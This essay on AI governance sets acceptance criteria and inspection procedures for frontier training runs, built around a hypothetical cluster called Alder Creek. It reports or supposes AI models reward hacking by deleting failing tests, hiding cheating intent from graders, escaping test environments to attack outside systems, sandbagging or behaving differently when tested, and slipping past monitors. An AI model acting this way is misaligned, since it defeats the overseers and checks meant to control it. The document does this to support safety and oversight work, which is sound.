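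The data criterion is weak because a sample can miss many forbidden documents. If an inspector checks 3,000 documents at random and finds none forbidden, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is forbidden. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, nearly 10 million could still be forbidden. A program could search every document, but it would need a precise definition of a forbidden document, which might or might not cover a chemistry textbook.

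The environment criterion is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, if a task asks the model to repair a program and the grader scores the share of tests that pass, the model can get full marks by deleting the failing tests. Training then makes it more likely to cheat again. The agents that check the environments will miss some ways to cheat, because the model gets far more attempts than they do.

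Staged violations measure how well the monitor catches the kinds of violations that somebody has already imagined. If it catches 300 in a row, that is good evidence that it misses fewer than 1% of those, but much weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds of misconduct that a more capable model might invent.

### The compute ceiling

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the arithmetic common in AI training. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer expects to use 40% of the peak. The whole cluster therefore performs

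100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

At that speed, the run reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it reaches 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The ceiling of 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP leaves about two and a half days of computing to repeat work lost in crashes.

Some of these numbers already have legal consequences. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act single out. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, a threshold Alder Creek would pass before the end of the third day.

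An inspector can check a compute ceiling in more than one way. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so for a model with a trillion weights, 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP corresponds to about 52 trillion tokens. If the developer declares only 26 trillion, it must explain whether it will train on the data twice or one of the figures is wrong. During the run, the inspector can compare the developer's count with the accelerators' logs and the electricity meter. The criterion must include a counting rule, because switching to less precise arithmetic can double the number of operations per second.

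But total compute is a poor measure of danger. If the developer adds 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total rises by only a tenth, yet the model learns to use tools and work through long problems during this stage. A compute ceiling, like any FLOP threshold, also becomes less effective as training methods improve.

The ceiling is still useful because it limits how far the developer goes beyond what it has already tested. If the developer's largest earlier model used 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, this run would roughly double that, and evidence from the earlier model would be somewhat relevant to the new one. A run 20 times the size of the earlier one would deserve much more suspicion, even if nobody could say what it would produce.

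### Safety cases and lists of criteria

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Belfield suggested that companies might submit one before a training run. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

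An inspector only has to check whether a criterion is met, but a reviewer has to be persuaded by a safety case and may reject it even if every fact in it is true. Suppose Alder Creek's developer claims that reinforcement learning will not damage other people's computers. It argues that the model's programs have no route out, that the monitor would detect it if they found one, and that the operators could then stop the run. The tests of the network, the monitoring and the stop procedure provide the evidence for these three steps.

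If the network barrier, the monitor and the stop each fail one time in 100, the developer might multiply the figures and claim that all three fail together once in a million. A reviewer should object that the stop helps only if the monitor raises the alarm, so harm follows when the barrier fails and either the monitor or the stop fails as well, which happens about once in 5,000 times. Even that figure assumes that the failures are independent. A model capable enough to get past the barrier may also be able to avoid alerting the monitor, much as badly routed cables let one fault disable several sets of safety equipment. All three safeguards could pass their tests without anybody noticing either problem.

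Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that developers write most AI safety cases to justify deploying a model they have already finished. In aviation, by comparison, engineers call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. An AI safety case should likewise cover decisions such as which data to leave out of pretraining, and it should stay in use until the developer retires the system.

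They also object to turning safety cases into hard standards. Safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets companies argue how they will meet them, so a fixed rule would defeat the purpose. They also dislike dividing the work into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because a choice made in one stage can create a hazard in another. These objections count against a separate list of criteria for each run, including the list above.

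I think the objections still allow criteria inside a case. Somebody has to decide on a particular day whether the run may start, and a document that is always open to revision can't settle that by itself. The developer could keep one case for the model's whole life and take the pass values for each decision from it, so a change in the argument would change the values for the next decision. Reactor licensing also takes its pass values from the safety analysis.

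Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. They cite the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Criteria help guard against paper safety because a failed test is harder to explain away than a weak argument.

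### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

The closest real example of acceptance for training runs comes from OpenAI, which began to stop and release its own runs after a series of accidents. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A rule that covered only training would have missed these incidents, so criteria for a run should also apply to every test of its checkpoints.

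OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first response. The company stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then examined each workload separately, restarting some under new controls and holding others until further changes were made. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while researchers used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

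OpenAI's monitoring did not previously cover every training run and test that used tools. The company now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, as a hold point should require when doubt remains.

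OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If half of Alder Creek's accelerators were generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, monitoring them would take the equivalent of another 10,000 accelerators. A developer who had not planned for that would be tempted to monitor only a sample of the attempts.

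On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training, and the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Teams of AI agents attacked the containment, and engineers fixed the weaknesses the agents found. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The restarted runs had no internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

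OpenAI made repairs a condition of restarting, but an outsider can't tell from a list of repairs which test result would have kept the runs from restarting. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar complaint about the company's rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous abilities. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm worse, and one at the Critical level could create entirely new ones. At the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

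The post points out that OpenAI may resume development once it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", and calls this circular because the company has never published the standard. OpenAI could follow its process perfectly and the public would still learn nothing. The post recommends that OpenAI publish its criteria before deciding whether a model has met them. The company might reasonably object that security details would help attackers, but it could still give the pass values to a regulator in confidence, which would stop it from changing them after seeing the results.

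### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

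The documentation would cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. A second team member would then write a dissent report, challenging the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team would have to respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, would review the result, and any one of them could veto the run. 卜 reports these details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If somebody later found a flaw that might invalidate the argument, OpenAI would start a procedure to pause every affected run.

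Some of the guidelines would make good acceptance criteria with little rewriting. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for records of what its agents do. An inspector could test this by trying to delete a record. OpenAI also recommends that automatic graders not see the model's written reasoning. If graders could penalize the model for admitting that it intends to cheat, it might learn to cheat without admitting it. An inspector could verify that the reasoning is hidden by checking the graders' inputs in the code.

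Other guidelines still need numbers. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall (they catch a large share of real violations), but an inspector would need to know whether 90% is enough. It also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to block the run if that rate exceeds a set threshold. This criterion is promising if the developer chooses the threshold before seeing the model's score. The advice to invest heavily in containment sets no condition that a run could fail.

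The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the weights can already be stolen during pretraining, and many important choices about data are made before that. Feakins and colleagues would probably call this another divided safety case.

### Reviews between stages, and who makes them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) places these checks in a longer sequence. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gets wider access to real systems, the case for its safety has to rest more on its alignment.

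The company has also built a central stop control. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it halts further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The control sits in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to remember to build one. Alder Creek's emergency stop allows 60 seconds, but it has to halt every accelerator.

OpenAI wrote these rules, ran the tests and decided whether it had passed. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The chief scientist's veto is valuable, but the same person is responsible for making the research succeed.

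Release schedules can override security concerns. Before the July attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI told the Times that it takes security concerns seriously and needs to move faster on them.

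David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that AI companies need the rigour of nuclear plants. He thinks new rules won't be enough without a change of culture, according to the description of his essay in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The faults at Vogtle support his view, because workers there broke detailed rules. But written criteria would have given the two employees a firmer basis than worry for going to the executives, and outside auditors with legal powers could have given them someone else to tell.

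### Thresholds based on what a model can do

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt successive capability thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before taking a model past each one. The proposal builds on an essay from eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI argues that without common thresholds, a careful company falls behind its rivals, as it says it did in September.

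OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity's advantage over FLOP is that it measures the model itself, so it reflects improvements in prediction that come from better training methods. Its disadvantage for acceptance is that nobody can measure it until the model exists.

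According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that comparing perplexity between companies is also difficult. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 600 bits of information to predict the same passage. The first divides it into 200 tokens, so it needs 3 bits per token and its perplexity is 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8. The second divides it into 250 tokens, so it needs 2.4 bits per token and its perplexity is about 5.3. The second model appears better, although both predict the passage equally well. Counting bits per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen.

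Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. That is a serious gap because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and would have to rely mainly on them in the later stages of training. The perplexity figures it has published come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

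For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests criteria for monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Such criteria suit acceptance better than a requirement that the model be safe, because testers can stage violations and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI has not said what share would be enough, and it accepts that applying such standards will always require some judgement.

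### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the decision and that the delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. The delay comes earlier in the process than the reviews in OpenAI's September guidelines, before there are any new weights to steal. But "satisfied" is not a measurable threshold, and Anthropic will judge its own progress.

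*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also sets out principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the law would block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day wait. A waiting period is easy to check, but the time is wasted unless somebody has to complete particular tests before it ends.

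Google DeepMind's published plans offered less of a hold point. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's commitment that its councils will review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This commitment does not itself require training to stop during that review. The same comparison quotes Anthropic's promise to make an "affirmative case", close in substance to a safety case, that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

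### Hold points during the run

New abilities can appear long after the initial acceptance, so the developer needs to stop and look for them. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework had an early version of this idea, calling for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more operations. If Alder Creek's first hold point came at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the schedule would be as follows.

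| Computation so far (FLOP) | Day of the run |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 |
| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 |
| 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12 |
| 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 23 |
| 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 46 |
| 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> (end of pretraining) | 90 |

The spacing of checks matters because an ability can appear over a small increase in compute. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase. It argues that another important change could take a threefold increase or less. If checks came at every doubling of compute, at least one would fall within a threefold increase, but at every quadrupling, an ability could go from absent to fully developed between two checks.

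Checking only at each doubling leaves a long gap at the end of a run, because the last doubling takes half the time. Alder Creek would go from day 46 to day 90 without a check, when the model is most capable. Adding checks on days 60 and 75 would leave at most 15 days between checks in that period.

Testing a partly trained model takes extra work. After pretraining alone, a model mostly continues text and may not follow instructions, so asking it simple questions may not reveal what it knows. OpenAI's draft called for fine-tuning a copy to bring out dangerous abilities before testing it. The testers must keep that copy at least as secure as the original because they have deliberately made it more dangerous.

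If training stopped for three days at each check, the first five hold points would add 15 days to a 90-day run. The developer could save a checkpoint and keep training while the testers work, but the cluster would complete another 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in those three days. At the first hold point, that would double the computation done so far, so the test result would be out of date when it arrived, whereas on day 46 it would add only about 6%.

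A sensible compromise would let pretraining continue during the tests if the weights already have the protection that bad results would require. A model in pretraining has no tools to act with, so the main danger is theft of the weights. Reinforcement learning with tools should stop completely during the tests, because every extra hour gives the model more chances to act.

For that stage, a schedule based on access is more useful than one based on FLOP. The developer could start with a small run, as OpenAI did while its largest run was on hold, and give the model only the tools it needs for simple tasks. Passing each hold point would allow a larger run or more tools. Events such as an alert that nobody answers in time or a newly discovered flaw in the containment should also trigger a hold. Changes to the training code would need their own rules.

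A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous abilities. Testers can compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary training tasks, where it is harder for the model to tell that it is being assessed. Even so, passing the tests at a hold point is stronger evidence of what the safeguards can stop than of what the model would do without them.

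The developer also has to decide beforehand how it will respond to each test result. The post about OpenAI's draft praised it for this kind of advance commitment, then withdrew most of the praise because the danger thresholds seemed too high. Frequent tests achieve little if almost no result can stop the run. By day 46, Alder Creek's developer will have used 110 million accelerator-hours, and a manager looking at a borderline score will find reasons to continue. If a certain score in a biology test is supposed to stop training until the weights are better protected, the developer should write down both the score and the required protection before day 1.

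## Inspecting, testing and deciding whether operation may begin

Alder Creek's inspection begins with documents. Six weeks before the provider wants to start, the inspectors receive the declared list of accelerators, the cable map, the approved firmware list, the suppliers' test logs and the developer's plan for the run, and check them for inconsistencies. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 similar accelerators need up to 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling might double that to 140. If the site has contracted for 300 megawatts of electricity, the provider has to explain what the other 160 are for.

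Staff may follow different procedures from the written ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. Inspectors can check for this by separately asking a few engineers to show the instructions they used last week.

Before they travel, the inspectors also decide how they will judge the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors write down their questions, measurements and conditions for success before seeing any results, as scientists do when they pre-register an experiment. This makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

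On site, the inspectors trace cables, search rooms and check the accelerators against the list. Then they witness the tests. The provider's engineers operate the equipment, because an outsider could break it, but the inspectors decide when each test happens and measure with their own instruments. The inspectors run the break-in attempts themselves.

When testing ends, the inspectors mark each criterion as passed, failed or not tested, and attach the accepted configuration. Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state what the auditors left out and why. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. A different official should then decide whether Alder Creek may start, since inspectors who have spent weeks with the provider's engineers may find it hard to refuse them. The first release would cover only pretraining.

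### How many accelerators to check

Software can collect signed identity reports from all 100,000 accelerators, but inspectors still have to open servers to confirm that the chips are in their listed locations. Checking every chip this way would be impractical, so they check a random sample.

If 1% of the accelerators are wrong, perhaps because the provider has swapped them for others, each random check has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing is about 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to about 5% at 298 checks, which gives the inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong accelerator. Dividing three by the share that is wrong gives approximately the number of checks needed for a 95% chance.

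The last column of the table assumes that a check takes ten minutes and that five teams work eight hours a day.

| Wrong accelerators | Share of the cluster | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 | 1.2 |
| 322 | 0.32% | 925 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 25,900 | 108 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | 396 |

A regulator can choose the row based on the hazard. About 322 of Alder Creek's accelerators could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days, so 925 checks are about right if the aim is to stop the provider from removing enough chips for such a run. Sampling is very unlikely to find a single tampered chip, so the criteria for firmware and management systems require testing every device.

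The formula also assumes that each check is independent, so inspectors should check one accelerator in each of 298 servers. This is slower than opening 38 servers and checking all eight accelerators in each, which makes 304 checks. But if the provider has altered whole servers, those 304 checks count as only 38, and the chance of finding a fault when 1% of servers are wrong drops to 32%.

### When random checks fail

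None of this works if the provider influences which accelerators the inspectors see. Suppose the 1,000 wrong accelerators are all in one hall, and the provider closes it because of a coolant leak. The inspectors could check every accelerator in the other halls and find none of the wrong ones. A subtler provider would leave the hall open, but whenever the inspectors picked an altered server, it would tell them that the server was under repair and that they should take the next one.

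The main remedy is for the provider to submit its final list before the inspectors draw random numbers to select servers. The inspectors then go straight to those servers and count any accelerator they can't examine as wrong. This rule is harsh on an honest provider with broken machines, but the provider can take those machines off the list before submitting it.

Sampling cannot detect a hidden second cluster, because the inspectors draw their sample from the declared list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the problem of showing that known data centres are doing only what their owners say from that of showing that nobody has an unknown one. Even a thorough inspection of Alder Creek covers only the known site.

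Inspectors have to look beyond the declared site to find an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can spread a training run over many small sites. If the manufacturer's records show that it shipped 101,000 accelerators to Alder Creek's provider but only 100,000 are accounted for, someone should ask where the other 1,000 are. Infrared images can reveal the heat of a large undeclared data centre, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but 1,000 accelerators and their cooling would use only about 1.4 megawatts, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary factory.

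People may be the better source here, because electricians, installers and network engineers would all have to keep quiet about a second cluster. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with relatively little preparation, but they call the effectiveness of both unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how well they lie. At Alder Creek, the inspectors could interview a few technicians from each shift without a manager in the room.

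### Checking what the cluster is doing

Even if the inspectors count every machine correctly, they can't check before the run what the machines will compute. During the trial job, though, they can test whether the provider's monitoring would catch an undeclared run later.

The simplest form of monitoring is compute accounting, in which the provider keeps a register of accelerator time. The register is only as reliable as the evidence behind its entries, so a verifier needs an independent way to confirm them.

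One way is workload classification, where software infers the type of job from outward signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised jobs. The method would also work poorly at Alder Creek because nearly everything there is AI training, and inspectors need to know whether it is the *declared* training.

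Recomputing can answer that question more directly. Scher and Thiergart cite the researcher Yonadav Shavit's 2023 work for the idea that a verifier could re-run parts of a declared job. At Alder Creek it might work like this:

1. At every training step, the cluster records a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the inspectors receive it at once, so nobody can alter the record later.
2. The cluster keeps full copies of the weights and data for the last few steps.
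3. After a step has finished, the inspectors may choose it for checking.
4. A separate cluster that both sides trust starts from the weights before that step, applies the declared code and data, and compares its result with the recorded weights.

If a step takes ten seconds, the 90-day run has 777,600 steps. Repeating one on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar accelerators would take about 17 minutes. If 1% of the recorded steps are false, 298 random checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one and would occupy the trusted cluster for about three and a half days. Comparing the repeated steps with the records requires a tolerance, because chips can round numbers slightly differently when they do the same sums in another order. Too wide a tolerance would let false steps pass. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved research problems, including how to test for code and data designed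 to fool this kind of partial re-run.

Recomputing shows that the declared work took place, but the provider could have done other work as well. Suppose the developer says its code runs the accelerators at 40% of their peak speed, when it can reach 44%. The declared run would then leave enough spare time for another 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 31 runs at the draft treaty's ceiling, and every sampled step would still match when recomputed. Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how fast the declared code can run, which Baker and colleagues also list as a problem. The trial job is a good opportunity to measure this speed, provided the developer isn't deliberately slowing its code down.

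A practical acceptance test would combine these methods. During the full-size trial, the inspectors would start an unlisted job on 322 accelerators with the help of one engineer sworn to secrecy. The provider would pass if its monitoring reported the job within a day. Nobody has proposed this test for a real facility, but it resembles the staged violations in the run's monitoring criterion.

### How ready the methods are

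*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (engineering work but no basic research), requires research and development, and speculative. Baker and colleagues instead say which of their six kinds of verification could begin soon. Three of the six rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, on devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and on sensors that measure things like power.

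| Method | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it may be cheating | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for spotting large users, near-term for recognising AI | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
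| Counters inside chips that measure total computation | Requires research and development | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Traffic interception, power sensors and recomputing | Probably possible to evade until research advances | Baker and colleagues |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Could start with little preparation, but with unclear effectiveness | Baker and colleagues |

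The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. A tamper-resistant version would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and another four years to spread widely enough. Alder Creek's accelerators would be obsolete by then.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions.

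| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system for a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Spend months checking records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
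| 3. High | Stay for years, with access to everything and continuous monitoring | Tampered chips, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Look continuously for active deception, with surprise inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

They wrote in January 2026 that neither of the two highest levels was feasible yet, and that both later dates depended on significant investment starting soon. They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

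At Alder Creek, inspectors working at Level 2 could test the doors, the network boundary and the emergency stop. But Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect undisclosed major training runs only at Level 3, and the hidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which takes a third of 1% of the cluster's time, is much smaller than a major run. A regulator that accepted Alder Creek today would have to say on the certificate that it had good evidence about theft but much weaker evidence about undeclared runs.

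### Who should inspect, and who should decide

The developer's own staff know the code, already have access and could finish the checks fastest, but they also want the training run to go ahead. Brundage and colleagues do not consider even a company's internal audit team independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

A paid outside auditor is more independent, but still depends on its customer. Financial regulators typically worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues think specialist auditors may struggle to stay below those limits because there are so few frontier AI companies. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That rule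 removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable result, but an auditor who fails Alder Creek may still not get the contract for the next site. For Level 3, Brundage and colleagues say the money must come from someone other than the audited company. For acceptance, the simplest arrangement would be for the provider to pay a fee to the regulator, which then chooses the auditor.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for long periods, with access similar to an employee's. They could notice things that a visitor would miss, such as a night shift that has stopped following the two-person rule. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi argues that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because providing it while protecting intellectual property is expensive and inconvenient. An evaluator embedded with Alder Creek's developer would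 see little of the building and the servers, which belong to the provider. After a year in the same office, an evaluator may also start to care about meeting the team's deadlines.

A government body can have the legal power to enter, and it doesn't depend on repeat business from the companies it inspects. Its usual weakness is a lack of expertise. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments acting alone would need enough skill, staff and speed to do the work. They also want an official "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

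It is probably best for licensed auditors to carry out the acceptance tests and for a public official to decide whether the facility may operate. The official should also control the random sample, since whoever chooses the sample can decide the outcome. Embedded evaluators could tell the auditors where to look.

Any of these arrangements will run short of qualified people. Inspecting Alder Creek takes experts in chip security, networks, physical break-ins and machine learning, and many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies that develop it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. The shortage is less severe for inspecting the facility than for inspecting the training run,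 because security testers and supercomputer engineers already do similar work.

Inspection adds to the risk of theft. To recompute part of a run, the inspectors need the weights, the data and the code, so their trusted cluster becomes another place where the model could be stolen. Their notes on the site's weaknesses would also help a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publishing a shortened report. The trusted cluster would also have to meet the same criteria for preventing theft as Alder Creek.

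### When a result is wrong or disputed

A test can fail a good facility or pass a bad one. When real violations are rare, false alarms are the more common error. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 500 innocent jobs, so only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Such an alert justifies checking the logs, but it is weak grounds for refusing permission to start.

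Repeated attempts create the opposite error. If a badly protected site has a 20% chance of passing a particular test by luck, and the provider may try five times, the site has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The rules should therefore allow a retest only after somebody has found and fixed the cause of the failure, or shown that the test went wrong. All results should stay on the record.

The inspectors also need to decide in advance which faults matter. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Any large company that looks hard will find thousands, so a criterion of no known faults would encourage companies to stop looking. It is better to fail Alder Creek only for a fault that makes one of the stated claims false, and give the provider a deadline to fix the rest.

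A provider who thinks the inspectors are mistaken should be able to say so before the decision is final. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in the draft, add missing evidence and have their objections recorded. In their scheme, remaining disputes would go to something like arbitration, and an appeal should not hold up the audit. For acceptance, it is more important that the site stays off during an appeal, so the appeal has to be quick. A panel of engineers could rule on a disputed measurement within a few days, and the provider could still challenge the legal basis of the decision in court.

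The public may also want to appeal against a pass. Neighbours of a reactor can request a hearing under narrow conditions, and they can read most of the design first. An outsider challenging Alder Creek's acceptance would know very little about it, so the published summary would have to include at least each criterion and its result.

### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to require official approval before a company begins a training run. Existing laws rely on disclosure, audits and powers to intervene later.

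California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for settled rules, and reports that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. California law also provides for a registry of auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

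Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold. This may be before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU, the UK nor the revoked American executive order set up an independent technical way to verify the computation that companies report.

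China requires security assessments and registration for many public AI services, but before the service opens to the public, not before training.

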